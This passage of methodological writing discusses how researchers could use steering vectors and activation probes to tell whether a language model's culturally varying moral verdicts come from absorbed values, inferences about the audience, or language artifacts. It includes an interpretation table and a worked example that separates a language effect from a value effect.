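If the universal vector worked for moral questions, adding it to a Turkish prompt would make the answers more typically Turkish, and adding it to a Russian prompt would make them more typically Russian. The vector would be the same in both cases, so the difference between the answers would have to come from elsewhere in the model. It could come from separate clusters of Turkish and Russian values, which the vector makes more influential, or from factual knowledge of what Turks and Russians think.

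The weak effect of language alone counts more against the absorbed-values explanation. If using Turkish were enough to activate Turkish culture in a model, stating the country should have added little, but on these questions it added a great deal. The result might not hold for moral values, because a model could learn the tone in which Turkish writers discuss divorce without inferring where a user lives.

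Researchers could repeat the experiment with moral dilemmas. They could build one vector from "I live in Turkey" and another from the answers that Turkish and American respondents typically give to the dilemmas, then test whether each vector changes the model's own verdicts or its predictions of Turkish opinion. If the country vector changed only the predictions, the mechanism that localizes names and customs would have little effect on the model's moral advice.

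### When a probe detects the language itself

Once researchers have a direction that predicts and changes a model's verdicts, they can compare how far activations lie along it in different languages. The table shows how they could interpret the results.

| Pattern inside the model | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|
| Activations differ between languages even when the prompt specifies the user and the adviser, and removing the difference closes the gap in verdicts | Absorbed value cluster |
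| The difference disappears when the prompt specifies the user's country and views, and changing those details in English reproduces it | Audience inference |
| The difference follows the stated adviser, whoever the user is | Author inference |
| Each language has its own direction, which changes verdicts in that language but not in others | Separate clusters, if the model understands both languages equally well |
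| Activations are the same in both languages but the verdicts differ | Translation, refusals, use of the scale, or a direction that misses the relevant value |

As with a nationality probe, the main danger is that the direction may represent the language itself rather than a value. Steering along it might then change the model's verdicts by making the model process the prompt more like Arabic text, which would look like evidence for an absorbed value.

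Veselovsky and colleagues built one set of vectors by subtracting the activations for English prompts from those for their translations. These vectors raised the share of local answers by about 8 percentage points, half as much as the vectors built by stating the country. The difference in activations between two languages also reflects grammar, vocabulary and script, so only part of it may concern culture.

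As with nationality, a researcher can avoid much of this problem by building a direction within each language and then averaging the directions. Here, the Arabic and English directions would each come from traditional and liberal answers in that language.

The activations for Arabic may still lie further along the combined direction for reasons unrelated to values, so she also needs neutral questions. Suppose that on questions about divorce, the average position is 1.0 in English and 1.6 in Arabic, while on questions about the weather it is 0.2 in English and 0.6 in Arabic. The language then accounts for a difference of 0.4 even when no value is at stake, which leaves

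(1.6 − 1.0) − (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.2

for divorce. Only this remaining 0.2 is a candidate for an absorbed value. She should also test the direction in a language that she did not use to build it, such as Korean, and check that steering an English prompt along it doesn't make the model start replying in Arabic.
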